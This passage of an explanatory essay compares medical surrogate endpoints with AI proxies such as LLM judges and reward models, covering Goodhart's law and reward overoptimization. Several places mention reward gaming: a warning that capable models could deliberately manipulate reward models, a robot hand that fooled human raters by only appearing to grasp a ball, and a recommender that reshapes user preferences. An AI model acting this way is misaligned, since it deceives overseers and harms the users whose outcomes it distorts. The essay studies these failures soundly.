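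Yan and colleagues asked what the judge's score added to facts a team already has, such as whether the test ran and what it cost to produce. Over 1,255 attempts, four smaller judges added no clear improvement. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, raised the AUC by 0.050, but simple counts, such as the number of files the agent had read, gave most of the same gain. When the researchers told this judge how the test had performed in its first run, the AUC of its score alone rose by 0.103, though the team already had much of that information. They conclude that a score of this kind means little unless its users know which judge produced it and what the judge had access to.

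Finally, developers should keep measuring the outcome after they adopt the marker. For product changes, they can do this with random audits. For reward models, they can collect new human comparisons during training and build a new reward model from them. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k. Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4 × β × d. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and the method does not reduce the loss from random error in the reward model.

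### What does not carry over

Training pushes much harder on a proxy than a drug does. A drug is a fixed molecule, and the strongest CETP inhibitors roughly doubled HDL. Best-of-n sampling can pick the highest-scoring of thousands of answers, which may be one the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning repeatedly shifts the language model toward answers that scored well, including those the reward model scored too highly by mistake. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which a drug cannot do to a blood test.

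How much pressure a proxy can stand depends on its rare, large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a measure as the goal plus an independent error. If very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution implies, they suggest that selecting a smaller share of candidates than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. A correlation of 0.9 would allow someone to select the top half and no fewer. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers is a selection of the top 0.1%.

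With normally distributed errors, the danger almost disappears. By their approximation, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 would remain useful until someone selected fewer than about one candidate in 50 billion. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* adds that the error need not be independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving under selection even though its correlation with the measure falls to zero, which the paper calls the benign case. A weakening correlation therefore does not prove harm. But if large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, selection can drive the goal toward its minimum. Developers would need to know which case describes their reward model, and the paper lists studies of such errors in real applications as future work.

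New AI methods also often lack comparable past trials. SABRE could draw on dozens of trials of bone drugs, but an AI team may replace its model, its training method and its judge before it has a record of 100 changes. Schultzberg says the strongest assumption in his paper is that the next change resembles the past ones. Medicine has the same problem less often, when a drug is the first in its class.

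AI developers can partly make up for this because they can observe the same case with and without the intervention. An engineer can run the old and new versions of a model on the same tasks and see on which tasks the score rose and on which the answer improved. If these are different tasks, the engineer has found the non-transitive pattern that produces the surrogate paradox. Drug trials cannot reveal this pattern directly. The method works only for outcomes that depend on the answer alone. Measuring the effect on what a customer or patient does next still requires a randomized experiment.

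The last difference is that some outcomes in AI are hard to measure. Deaths and fractures are expensive to count, but doctors agree on what they are. There is no comparable way to count whether an answer is honest, or whether advice serves someone well over several years. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the people rating it could not tell the difference. The system can also change the outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm that gradually alters what its user likes, and point out that a test on fixed data cannot detect this. In such cases an audit can only compare one proxy with another, and the two may agree because they share the same errors, as the score and the keyword rule did in Weon and Kang's example.
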